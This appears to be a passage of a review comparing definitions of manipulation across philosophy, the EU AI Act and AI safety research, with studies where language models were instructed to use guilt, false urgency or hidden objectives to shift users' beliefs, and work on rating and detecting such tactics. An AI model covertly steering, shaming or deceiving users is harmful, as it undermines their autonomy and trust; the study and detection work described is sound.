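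A more serious difficulty is that the good effects depend on what people already associate with the word. Regulators take a charge of manipulation seriously because they think of swindlers and people like Iago. Suppose a campaigner defines manipulation so broadly that it covers any prompt to watch another video, and announces that a company manipulates millions of children. If officials know her definition, the announcement may not worry them much. If they don't, they may act because they have misunderstood her. She would then be influencing them through a false impression, which is close to what she accuses the company of doing.

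Willemsen and Reuter's results suggest that such misunderstandings are likely. If a speaker can hardly call someone manipulative without criticising them, readers may well take the word as an accusation even when a researcher has defined it neutrally.

Even a careful writer can find it hard to leave the condemnation out. In *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising*, the legal scholar Zard (2024) complains that some earlier work offers policymakers no practical concepts. Zard then develops a "purely analytic" framework for deciding how far personalised advertising manipulates consumers, and leaves how wrong this is to another publication. Yet Zard also calls manipulation the most severe concern about such advertising, which makes little sense unless we already assume that manipulation is bad.

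The condemnation that the word "manipulation" ordinarily carries does the most harm when a new definition covers innocent behaviour. Klenk's indifference account, for instance, counts a father's lullaby as manipulation. If a newspaper used that account to report that most parents manipulate their children, few readers would realise that the claim included acts like singing lullabies.

Conversely, if people learn that lullabies count as manipulation, they may stop taking the charge seriously. Klenk reports that Kenton and colleagues (2021) defended a broad conception for AI systems because a design that avoids more kinds of influence should be safer, though they conceded that their conception might be too broad. Klenk fears that such breadth would make it less clear what manipulation is and impose too many requirements on designers. A chatbot that had to avoid everything resembling manipulation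 might be unable to comfort a grieving user.

We don't know whether a broader definition would make readers too alarmed or not alarmed enough. The effect may differ between people who have read the definition and people who have only seen a headline. Researchers could test this by giving participants a broad definition, a narrow one or none, and then asking them all how serious the same complaint about an app is.

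### Whose choices do we call manipulated?

Saying that someone was manipulated can also discredit that person. The writer Sarah Skwire complains that people can use such claims to dismiss the choices of the poor. Suppose a woman on a low income buys her son expensive trainers. A disapproving commentator says that advertising manipulated her, without asking why she bought them. She may have done so because other children bully her son about his shoes. When a well-paid lawyer buys a watch that he first saw in an advert, the same commentator assumes that he bought it because he likes watches.

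A broad definition makes this easier. If nearly all advertising is manipulation, critics can say that almost any purchase resulted from it, and they are most likely to say so about purchases they wouldn't make themselves. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that manipulation, like paternalistic coercion, is wrong partly because it replaces people's own choices with those of outsiders, who are likely to know less about their lives. This strengthens Skwire's complaint, because an official who overrules the mother on the grounds that an advert must have manipulated her does the same thing.

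Skwire's complaint doesn't show that the charge of manipulation is always condescending. A lender that advertises a low price and adds fees at the last step takes advantage of its customers, and poorer customers can least afford the fees. If we refused to call this manipulation for fear of insulting them, we might leave them with less protection.

We can reduce the risk by requiring critics to point to something the influencer did, such as hiding the fees, instead of inferring manipulation from a purchase that looks unwise. Definitions that mention the target's self-interest, such as the one Anne Barnhill proposed in 2014, need particular care. To apply hers to the trainers, we have to judge what is in the mother's interest, which an outsider can easily get wrong.

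### A loose definition for a legal right

These problems have led some writers to ask less of a definition. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, for example, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) counts a statement or action as manipulative when it doesn't "sufficiently engage" people's ability to reflect and deliberate before they choose.

The definition depends almost entirely on the word "sufficiently", which leaves us to decide how much reflection each situation calls for. A friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice may not engage much reflection, but Sunstein doesn't think we have to call this manipulation. Barnhill (2016), in *I'd Like to Teach the World to Think*, objects that the definition leaves out some manipulation. People often like a drink because it tastes good and comes in a pretty bottle, without deliberating about it, and there is nothing wrong with that. But someone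 can manipulate them by feeding "bad inputs" into this response, even though the situation doesn't call for deliberation.

Sunstein's 2025 book on manipulation proposes a right not to be manipulated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explores what this right would mean for law and public policy in areas such as artificial intelligence, deepfakes, nudges, social pressure and "sludge", his word for deliberately making something needlessly difficult to discourage people from doing it. In his summary of the book, *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, he describes manipulation as trickery that prevents people from using their capacity for deliberation, such as burying key terms in fine print.

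Social pressure and sludge can both work without trickery, so this description seems to fit only part of what he discusses. The loose fit may be acceptable if the right mainly guides legislators, who can write specific rules against hidden fees and tiring cancellation procedures. Companies then only have to follow those rules. The looseness would matter much more if anyone could sue for a violation of the right itself. Judges would have to decide how much deliberation a shopper needs before buying a drink, and companies would have to guess how they would rule.

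### Naming what is troubling

Barnhill goes further in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection. She argues that when people call an online influence manipulative, we should find out which feature troubles them and then ask whether that feature is a problem. She thinks we usually don't need to decide whether the influence is manipulative.

One of her examples is Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign, which built a database of people who might vote for him and the issues they cared about most. It then contacted them about his positions on those issues. Suppose that all the messages were true and informative. This was not psychological manipulation on one of the definitions that Faden and Beauchamp gave in 1986, because the messages worked through voters' understanding. Sunstein's definition requires us to decide whether voters reflect sufficiently if they consider only a few of a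 candidate's policies. Noggle's 1996 definition requires us to ask how well informed a voter should ideally be.

Barnhill doubts that philosophers will agree on a definition soon. She also thinks that deciding whether such campaigning counts as manipulation wouldn't help us much, because we would still have to decide whether it is a problem and what to do about it. We can ask directly whether it is acceptable for a candidate to tell each voter only about the policies that voter is likely to support. People who disagree about the word "manipulation" can still discuss that question.

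A neat definition may even lead philosophers to overlook problems. Defining manipulation as hidden influence, for example, excludes an advert that openly stirs up racist fears. Philosophers who investigated only what fits this definition would ignore the advert, although people had good reason to complain about it. Barnhill calls this "a kind of practical ethics malpractice".

Her method also covers harms that definitions focused on individual targets can miss. Suppose a political group uses thousands of fake accounts to make a candidate look popular. Each voter who sees them may be only slightly misled, but together the accounts can distort public opinion and win the candidate real supporters. Barnhill suggests that people who say someone has manipulated an election may be worried about this larger effect, or about interference by someone who should have stayed out, such as a foreign government.

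Her advice suits ethicists and legislators who are free to choose their own words, but it is less helpful to a judge who has to apply a law that already prohibits "manipulation". If we follow her advice, we can still use philosophers' accounts of manipulation, even if they fail as definitions. As Barnhill acknowledges, these accounts are a good source of the kind of questions she asks, such as whether an influence is covert, whether it plays on a weakness and whether it fails to engage reflection in a situation that calls for it.

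### Looking for another right

Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, holds that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right the target has against interference, and that this infringement is what makes it wrong. According to Parmer, Gibert thinks this lets us set aside the intractable question of what manipulation is and investigate people's rights directly.

Parmer doubts that rights are any easier to agree about. We might have a right against manipulation itself, and we would probably have to know what manipulation is to find out whether we do. In one of Gibert's cases, Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue doesn't want him. Gibert says this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer calls that explanation ad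 hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of which rights against interference people have. Gibert would also have to explain why we have a right not to be misled but no right not to be manipulated.

It is reasonable, though, to believe in a right not to be misled, and many people who can't define manipulation would agree that Molly misled Tom. Mike's guilt trip is harder for Gibert, because Mike might not mislead Janice. If he wrongs her, it is hard to name the right he infringes except as a right against such guilt trips. Gibert could answer that Mike does nothing wrong, but many people who complain about such treatment from their relatives would disagree.

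Her approach may still be useful to a regulator where the law already recognises a suitable right. For example, an agency that wants to stop a shop from using a false deadline can rely on customers' right to accurate information, without having to prove that the shop manipulated anyone.

### Separate words for separate jobs

If different users need different definitions, they could also use different words. For example, a legislator can use Sunstein's term "sludge" to restrict needlessly difficult cancellation procedures without settling whether they are manipulation. In Jongepier and Klenk's collection, Nathan Wildman, Natascha Rietdijk and Alfred Archer use "affective powerlessness" for cases where someone or something else has a large amount of power over a user's emotions. They regard this as a distinct injustice that online manipulation can cause in extreme cases.

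Klenk's distinction between manipulating and being manipulated could serve a similar purpose. To punish someone, a court has to establish what that person did, but a fund that compensates victims might only need to know what happened to them. If both used the single word "manipulation", the fund might reject claims from customers whom an automatic tool had misled, just because nobody had intended it.

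New words have drawbacks too. Few people outside a field will know what "affective powerlessness" is, whereas everybody understands a victim who says "they manipulated me." Researchers who use separate terms may also overlook work on the same problem under another name. A qualified term such as "covert manipulation" or "manipulation by pressure" avoids much of this trouble. Readers can see what the research is about and are less likely to assume that a finding about one kind of manipulation applies to every kind.

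## Which definitions have law and AI research adopted?

Legislators and AI researchers have mostly kept the word "manipulation" and attached their own conditions to it. Applying these conditions to the same case shows how much they differ. Klenk's health assistant looks through a user's purchases and tells her, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." Suppose she knows that a machine wrote this, and she has agreed to let it read her purchase history. The developer openly advertises the assistant as a way to eat better, and has trained it to get users to order healthier food. She feels ashamed, cancels the meal and orders a salad.

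Many people would probably call the message manipulative, since it works much like a guilt trip, though some might just call it rude.

### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits a practice that meets all of these conditions:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal techniques that people are not conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
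- The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- This leads them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

*Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the ban applies only to systems that meet all of the conditions.

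The European Commission's original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques. The change moved the Act's text away from the hidden influence account, but the same analysis describes the ban as aimed at manipulation that the individual doesn't notice. That reading is hard to reconcile with the word "or" in the second condition, and it matters for our user because she notices that the assistant is shaming her.

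The Act doesn't define "manipulative techniques", so applying its second condition requires a definition from elsewhere. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written before the Act was final, proposed identifying such techniques by a system's incentives, its intent and how covert its influence is. It also conceded that covertness is only a proxy, because guilt trips can be manipulative without being covert.

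The word "purposefully" raises a similar difficulty. It seems to require intent, but an effect alone can satisfy the next condition, and the Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. The two conditions are compatible if "purposefully" describes what a technique is for rather than what anyone intended. The page-testing tool with the restarting clock would then count as purposeful, whatever the shop owner intended.

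The shaming message could well count as a manipulative technique, and it does change what the user orders. But Article 5(1)(a) doesn't prohibit the message, because swapping a meal for a salad is not significant harm. The same message could be prohibited for a different user. Joshua Krook's *Manipulation and the AI Act* mentions a chatbot that gave weight-loss advice to someone with an eating disorder. If our assistant shamed such a person about her meals, significant harm would be reasonably likely.

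The requirement of significant harm excludes much of what people call manipulation. If a chatbot did what Mike does to Janice, and made her feel so guilty that she cancelled her trip to New York, a court might not regard the lost holiday as significant harm. The same goes for a false deadline that costs each customer a few pounds. Under the Act's explanatory recitals, common commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. Yet marketing was the most common example of unconscious manipulation in two of Osman's surveys.

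There are good reasons for a high threshold in this kind of rule. According to *Chapter II*, a guide on an independent website about the Act, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, and no assessment, documentation or consent can make a prohibited practice lawful. Klenk points out that some people might willingly adopt a health assistant that uses effective but manipulative tactics. Without the harm condition, the Act might forbid them to use an assistant they had asked to be hard on them.

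A practice that the ban doesn't cover can still be illegal. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) stress that consumer protection and data protection law continue to apply. They also say that if a general-purpose chatbot is reasonably likely to manipulate people and cause them significant harm, its provider should comply with the ban by building in safeguards, restricting certain uses and informing users before releasing it. So the developer of our assistant can't wait until after release to consider whether any of its customers have eating disorders.

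The guidelines leave researchers more freedom. A developer may experiment with manipulative techniques before a product is on the market, and scientists may study how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli. However, the exclusion for product development doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

Krook argues that the Act will still miss an important kind of harm. The Act covers harm that accumulates over time, but a chatbot can worsen someone's state of mind over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. If it makes one mildly shaming remark a day for a year, it may be impossible to say which remark did the damage, or which decision the user would otherwise have made. Krook also cites evidence that labeling a system as a machine can deepen users' trust in it, so such labels may not help either.

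We don't yet know how authorities will handle cases like these. The prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August, but in early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum reported that nobody had announced any enforcement action.

### A wide net for safety

Kenton and colleagues, whose 2021 definition Klenk finds too broad, were writing for people who build language systems. On their definition, such a system manipulates a person if she takes in something it communicates and responds in a way that benefits the system, for at least one of these reasons:

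- the system has bypassed her rational deliberation;
- she has adopted a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an unsuitable emotion;
- she is under pressure, because the system will impose some cost on her if she doesn't comply.

This disjunctive definition requires neither intent nor harm, so it covers some influence that few people would call manipulation, such as a frightening picture of a smoker's lungs, a story that plays on the reader's emotions, or a joke that briefly misleads its audience. Kenton and colleagues accepted this for the sake of safety, even where the influence benefits people. Such a broad definition makes sense for flagging possible manipulation, since someone can review each case and dismiss the harmless ones. It is less suitable for a published count, because a chatbot that often tells emotional stories to children could appear more manipulative than one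 that occasionally defrauds people.

Kenton and colleagues narrow their definition by requiring that the system benefit. We don't ordinarily think that manipulators have to gain anything, and it isn't always clear what a human manipulator gains. But developers know what they trained a system to achieve, so they can check whether the person's response improves its score. If it doesn't, Kenton and colleagues treat the system's behaviour as an error, not as manipulation.

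Under this definition, our health assistant manipulates its user. Its developer trained it to bring about choices like her salad, and her shame is probably excessive for one meal. Even if her shame isn't excessive, she may have given in to avoid another scolding. If she had shrugged and eaten the original meal, the assistant would not have manipulated her, because she wouldn't have responded in a way that benefits the system.

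Now suppose the developer had trained the assistant only to imitate internet text, and it had picked up the sentence from a dieting forum. The salad would not improve its score, so the same words with the same effect would count as an error. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues object that we have to consider the whole training process, including the data, not only the objective. This seems right, since a system that learned from imitation to shame people is no better for its users than one that learned it from reward.

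### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation could include and the problems with each, but they don't settle on a definition.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would increase its reward during training. One way to check is to draw a diagram of the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward, with arrows from causes to effects. The system has an incentive to control something if a path leads from its decisions through that thing to the reward. In our case, the message causes shame, the shame changes the order, and the new order earns the reward, so the assistant has an incentive to make the user ashamed. If the developer instead rewarded the assistant only for stating nutritional facts correctly, no path to the reward would run through her feelings.

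An incentive is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for manipulation. A system may never learn to act on its incentive, and an untrained system could in principle produce a guilt-tripping message by chance. Requiring *intent*, in the machine sense of planning for an outcome, excludes such accidents, but researchers don't agree on how to measure it.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. An obvious way to measure this is to ask her, but she may be mistaken about how the system works, and the question itself may prompt her to say that the system influenced her. Carroll and colleagues nonetheless side with the hidden influence account and think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. When a person notices the influence, they call it persuasion if she meaningfully assents to it and coercion if she doesn't.

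Our user knows what the assistant is doing. If she thinks "fair enough" and orders the salad, "persuasion" doesn't fit well, because it suggests that she learned something about the meal. If she orders the salad while resenting the remark, "coercion" doesn't fit well either, because it suggests that she had no acceptable alternative, and she could have ignored a rude message from an app. The ordinary concept of manipulation is useful partly because it covers cases like this.

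Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition of *harm* on which a system harms a person overall if she would have been better off had it not acted as it did. To apply this definition, we have to decide what would have happened instead. Comparing people with how they were before doesn't work, because they change anyway, and a news service that keeps its readers informed changes them for the better. For the health assistant, we could compare the shaming message with no message, a polite one or a different app. The user might be worse off than with a polite message but better off than with none.

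Some researchers avoid these judgements by classifying all intentional influence as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues reply that many systems are useful because they influence people. For example, software can order maths exercises so that students learn more. And if a student asked a recommender system to get her interested in maths, it would be strange to say that the system manipulated her by doing so.

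### Choices people would stand by

In 2024, the philosopher Christian Tarsney proposed that an AI system's statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, which are better than their actual ones but not perfect. Tarsney thinks we should hold AI-generated content to stricter standards than we ordinarily apply to human speech, and he meant this test to support them.

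Whether the assistant manipulates our user then depends on which meal she would endorse if she were calm and well informed. If she would endorse the salad, the message isn't manipulative, however unpleasant it is. If she would endorse the original meal, perhaps because it was her first treat in a month, the message is manipulative. In that case, a courteous message with accurate calorie counts would also be manipulative if it led her to choose the salad, for instance by making her forget about the treat.

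The test requires no view about a machine's intentions, and it explains why a true statement can still be objectionable. But it departs from ordinary usage because it gives little weight to the method of influence. We would normally say that a man who guilt-trips his sister into a decision she later endorses has manipulated her, even if we are glad about the result. The test is also hard to apply before a product is released, because different users would endorse different choices.

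### Definitions in current research

Research from 2025 and 2026 has not settled on one of these approaches. Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues (2025), in *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research*, define manipulation as an intentional algorithmic attempt to change a person's behaviour. They admit that this covers everything from persuasion to coercion. They don't require covertness, because surveys suggest that many people are fully aware of online manipulation.

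They define manipulation this broadly because they want to judge the ethics of each case separately. They note that if every attempt to change behaviour were unethical, every electoral campaign would be too. Under this definition, both the shaming message and "Would you like to see some lighter options?" are manipulation. The definition suits an ethical review that then examines every case, but a designer can't use it to decide which of the two messages to rewrite.

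*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, by Smith and colleagues, defines AI manipulation much more narrowly, as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. Our assistant's objective is stated on its packaging, so it doesn't manipulate anyone in this sense. It would if it covertly steered users towards salads from a restaurant that paid its developer.

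Unlike the AI Act's ban, the definition of "harmful manipulation" in Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* does not require bad consequences. It requires only that an influence deliberately undermine a person's reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is damage to a person's autonomy, and in their view all manipulation causes it, including attempts that fail. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the manipulation changes what someone believes or does, and the change is bad for them.

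They give several reasons for including effects well below the Act's threshold. Causing serious harm in an experiment would be unethical. They also want to detect a variety of harms, and a small harm to each person may add up to a large one for society. A developer testing a model before release can observe its behaviour but not yet its consequences in the world.

The approach builds on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), which sorts manipulation by the mechanisms it uses. On this view, deception, for example, carries a high level of process harm because it always circumvents rational decision-making. Akbulut and colleagues drew a list of manipulative cues from this work that includes appeals to guilt, so they would almost certainly count the shaming message as manipulative, even if the user laughed at it.

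Google DeepMind uses a far higher threshold in its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities that would call for extra safeguards. The September 2025 version covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe, large-scale harm as a foreseeable result. The company therefore has two thresholds for "harmful manipulation", one for counting individual messages and one for deciding whether a model is dangerous. Both are reasonable for their purpose, but a reader who sees only the phrase can't tell which is meant. Akbulut and colleagues report that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have also referred to harmful manipulation or related concepts in public documents.

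Auditors who have only a transcript can't tell from it whether a system intended anything. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing generative AI, therefore drops intent from its definition of deception. A system deceives if it misrepresents something important, judged against the documents and other records that the auditor treats as the truth. It can do so by contradicting those records or by presenting something as more certain than they justify.

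"You should be ashamed of yourself" makes no factual claim that an auditor could compare with a record, so the message isn't deceptive in this sense. It might be deceptive if it implied that the meal broke the user's diet plan when the plan allowed it. Deception in the auditor's sense also includes cases that aren't manipulation, whereas Akbulut and colleagues treat all deception as manipulation. For example, a system that confidently misstates a meal's calories by mistake deceives in the auditor's sense without deliberately circumventing anyone's reasoning.

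### What two recent evaluations count

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a question about public policy, investments or food supplements and gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the question with the model, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. The researchers also instructed the model to use particular manipulative cues with half of these participants, and not to deceive the other half or invent misinformation.

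The researchers measured the process by counting the model's responses that contained at least one of eight cues. These included appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform and attacks on an outside group. Another language model did the counting, which covered only the conversations about public policy. It found cues in 30.3 per cent of responses when the tested model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent when it did not.

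The researchers measured outcomes by checking whether people's opinions moved in the direction the model was arguing for, and whether people then acted on them, for example by agreeing to sign a petition or giving up part of their bonus. They call this "persuasive efficacy" because good arguments, as well as manipulative cues, can change opinions. Someone who changes her mind about a policy after hearing a relevant fact counts as much towards this measure as someone who gives in to guilt.

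The two measures gave quite different results. In the policy conversations, the model used cues more than three times as often when told to manipulate, but this made no significant difference to people's opinions or actions. The model was more effective than the cards whether or not it was told to manipulate. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour. This doesn't prove that guilt backfires, since the model may have used it when a participant was already resisting. But we can't estimate how much a system influences people by counting how often it uses such cues.

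Smith and colleagues instead measured how far people's beliefs moved towards a language model's harmful hidden objective. In their experiment, 488 people sought advice from the model, some of them through an interface that pointed out the model's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives as they talked. People's beliefs moved 78 per cent less with the interface than without it.

This is good evidence that the interface protected people from this model, but it is less clear what it shows about manipulation as Smith and colleagues define it. Their definition requires a hidden objective, and the interface exposed the objective. If participants read and believed the disclosures, any remaining influence was no longer manipulation by that definition, although the experiment measured it in the same way. The researchers also made the model subtler because participants in a pilot study often recognised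 the manipulation by themselves, so the result may not apply to open shaming.

### One message, different verdicts

The table lists the verdicts on the health assistant as described at the start, with an open purpose, an informed user and no serious harm.

| Definition | Verdict on the shaming message | A change that could alter the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Not prohibited, because there is no significant harm | The user has an eating disorder |
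| Kenton and colleagues | Manipulation | The user ignores the message |
| Carroll and colleagues, with covertness required | Persuasion or coercion | The user doesn't realise how the assistant is influencing her |
| Tarsney | Not manipulation if she would endorse the salad on reflection | She would endorse the original meal |
| Ruohonen and colleagues | Manipulation | The assistant isn't trying to change her order |
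| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Not manipulation, because the objective is open | The assistant secretly promotes a sponsor |
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | Manipulation, because it appeals to guilt | The assistant gives only relevant facts |
| *ASSERT* (deception only) | Not deception | The message misrepresents her diet plan |

Most of the changes in the last column leave the message's wording the same. They concern the user's health, her reaction, her considered preferences or the developer's business, and a researcher who has only the text won't know any of these.

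The same assistant can have very different manipulation rates, each correct under its own definition. Suppose that 1,000 users receive the shaming message, and 400 of them change their order because of it. On reflection, 100 of the 400 would have preferred to keep their original meal. Ten have an eating disorder, and the message is likely to harm them seriously. A researcher who counts appeals to guilt will report a manipulation rate of 100 per cent. The rate is 40 per cent on the definition of Kenton and colleagues and 10 per cent on Tarsney's. Only 1 per cent of the cases would meet the AI Act's harm condition, and a researcher who requires a hidden objective will report no manipulation.

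If two laboratories used different definitions and published figures of 40 and 10 per cent for their assistants, a reader might wrongly conclude that one assistant was four times as manipulative as the other. We also cannot convert one figure into the other with a fixed formula. The proportion of users who change their order, or who would later regret it, will differ between products, and in the Google DeepMind experiments there was no stable relation between how often a model used manipulative cues and how much it influenced people.

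Results can be hard to compare even when researchers share a definition. Some studies report the share of replies that are manipulative and others the share of people who receive such a reply, so a chatbot that makes one guilt-tripping remark in a conversation of twenty replies scores 5 per cent on the first measure and 100 per cent on the second. Results also vary with the topic and the participants' country. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between India and one of the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, and their model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. Simulated conversations also contained more manipulative cues than conversations with real people.

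Researchers could solve part of the problem by publishing complete conversations, which others could then score under a different definition. The conversations would be enough for counting guilt trips and false claims. To apply the AI Act or Tarsney's test, researchers would also have to find out what happened to the users afterwards, or what the users would have chosen with more time and information.

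## Can ordinary people's judgements be used to train and test AI systems?

A developer who can't choose between these definitions might try to do without one by training the system on people's judgements of which outputs are manipulative. Klenk doubts that this settles what manipulation is, because it relies on those people being able to spot manipulation.

### How ratings get into a system

Klenk has in mind a procedure that Ouyang and colleagues used in 2022 to improve the language model GPT-3. People first write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. They then rank several of the model's own answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings. Finally, the reward model scores many new answers, and training adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher.

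*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) points out that people can use feedback to teach a system things they can judge but can't demonstrate. Avoiding manipulation looks like a good candidate, since many people who couldn't define manipulation can recognise some of it. But the system learns to satisfy a reward model, which only approximates the raters' judgements, and those judgements may be mistaken. Kenton and colleagues compare such failures to the mistake of "rewarding A, while hoping for B".

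What an AI system learns about manipulation depends on what raters are asked. Raters asked whether an output is "manipulative", without a definition, apply the ordinary concept, and the reward model learns to predict their judgements, including their mistakes. Raters given a definition will probably apply a mixture of it and what they already meant by the word. If raters say only which of two answers they prefer, their views about manipulation matter only as far as they affect that preference. Someone who enjoys flattery may prefer a flattering answer even though he would call it manipulative if asked.

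Developers also use human judgements to test AI systems. They often have another language model do the rating because it is cheaper, but they check its ratings against people's labels, and that model learned the word "manipulation" from human writing.

### What raters can't see

Klenk says that users have a questionable record of detecting manipulation, and the experiment in which most people noticed nothing odd about a manipulative AI agent supports this. Other people notice that something is wrong but can't identify it. In an interview for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, one participant felt that the chatbot was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how" until labels on the messages named the tactics.

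A paid rater is in some ways better placed than the target to judge manipulation, since she can reread the conversation and has nothing at stake. But she may lack facts that the target knows. If she sees only the line "you promised to give it to me!", which can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder, she can't tell whether there was a promise. She might find out from the rest of the conversation, but she may still not know why the speaker brought the promise up.

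Klenk doubts that the words alone can show manipulation. That seems right about guilt trips but a little too strong in general. If we know that an offer never ends, "Only two hours left!" is good evidence of manipulation, whatever else the seller was thinking.

The sentence about the promise can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. If half the raters call it manipulative and half don't, and the data don't include what distinguishes the two uses, the reward model will learn to give the sentence a middling score in both cases. The trained system will then be slightly less likely to produce the guilt trip, but also the fair reminder.

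### How far do raters agree?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MentalManip*, collected 4,000 conversations from film scripts and recruited 17 students to label them. Three students read each conversation and said whether it contained elements of mental manipulation. All three agreed about 2,915 conversations, or 73 per cent. They would have agreed about a third of the time if they had answered at random but said yes equally often. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.596, on a scale where 0 means people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 means they always agree. Wang and colleagues had expected only moderate agreement because they consider the judgement very subjective.

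Agreement was lower, at 0.429, when five students labelled conversations between several people for *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025). The students found manipulation through anger or shaming fairly easy to label, but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. Missing facts could explain this, since innocent people deny things too, and we can't tell that someone is feigning innocence unless we know what they did.

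Raters also disagree about how manipulative a conversation is. For *The Hidden Puppet Master*, two trained raters scored 17 conversations for manipulation on a scale from 1 to 5 and gave the same score to only six. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that here gives credit for near misses, was 0.61.

People agree much more when they answer narrower questions. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, coders sorted chatbots' replies to a goodbye by tactic and reached an alpha of between 0.91 and 1, depending on the app. They didn't have to decide whether ignoring a goodbye is manipulation, because the researchers had already decided that when they drew up the list of tactics. The result shows that people can recognise these tactics reliably, but they might still disagree about whether to call them manipulation.

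Deception is easier to label too. For *DECOR* (2026), two specialists judged 600 scenarios in which they could see both a model's written reasoning and its final answer. Their agreement (kappa) was above 0.8 in most subject areas, but only 0.554 for answers about education. Raters who see both can check whether the answer contradicts the reasoning, but they usually have nothing so definite to compare when deciding whether an appeal to guilt goes too far.

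A narrow question doesn't help much if it contains a vague standard. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three researchers agreed on criteria and then judged 24 outputs from a model that helps with creative work. They agreed fairly well about whether the model policed the user's tone (0.630) but hardly at all about whether it was sycophantic (0.111), because they differed over how much agreeableness was excessive. The second figure exaggerates their disagreement, since they answered yes so often that many matches would be expected by chance, and the score discounts those.

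### Are models better raters?

A model can agree with people on a factual question more often than people agree with each other. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), raters recorded which considerations a chatbot had raised in a conversation. Pairs of people agreed 72.9 per cent of the time, while a language model agreed with people 79 per cent of the time. This is possible because either person in a pair can make a careless mistake, while a careful model disagrees with a person mainly when that person makes one.

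Ordinary people's judgements are harder to use when the task is to identify manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a model judge agreed with experts' labels on 94.8 per cent of clear examples, but with laypeople's labels on only 57.3 per cent of a more difficult set. Experts then labelled a few of the difficult cases. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the experts' agreement with the model was 0.15 and their agreement with the laypeople was −0.046.

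The Google DeepMind team suggests that the model recognises manipulative cues more consistently than laypeople do. That is possible, but 0.15 is also close to chance. The difficult set also contained no obviously innocent responses, and agreement would probably have been higher on a normal mixture. Still, developers most need raters for borderline cases, where the choice between experts and laypeople could greatly affect what a system learns.

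In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 14 trained annotators score 1,680 conversations for fifteen manipulation strategies, and compared their totals with a model's. The model's totals were mostly between 20 and 40, while some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120. After they adjusted all the scores to the same average and spread, the correlation between the model's totals and the annotators' was 0.459. Yue and colleagues call this strong evidence that the model is reliable.

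That seems too generous. With a correlation of this size, one set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. The adjustment also removes any disagreement about the overall amount of manipulation, which is what a developer would most like to know. Some of the mismatch may arise because the model was told that covert manipulation can be as slight as one unnecessary expression of sympathy, which an annotator with an ordinary concept of manipulation might find hard to accept.

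### When most of the flags are wrong

If manipulation is rare, even fairly good raters can be wrong about most of the outputs they flag as manipulative. In an invented example, a developer collects 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are manipulative. The raters catch 60 per cent of these, which is 30, and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the other 950, which is 95. They judge 885 outputs correctly, but only 30 of their 125 flags (24 per cent) are right.

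Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they used GPT-4 to search a large collection of film dialogue. They checked 1,378 conversations it had flagged and judged only 464 (34 per cent) to be manipulative. In their finished dataset, where more than two-thirds of the conversations are manipulative, about 79 per cent of GPT-4's flags were right. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but at any given error rate, a larger share of flags will be wrong when manipulation is rarer.

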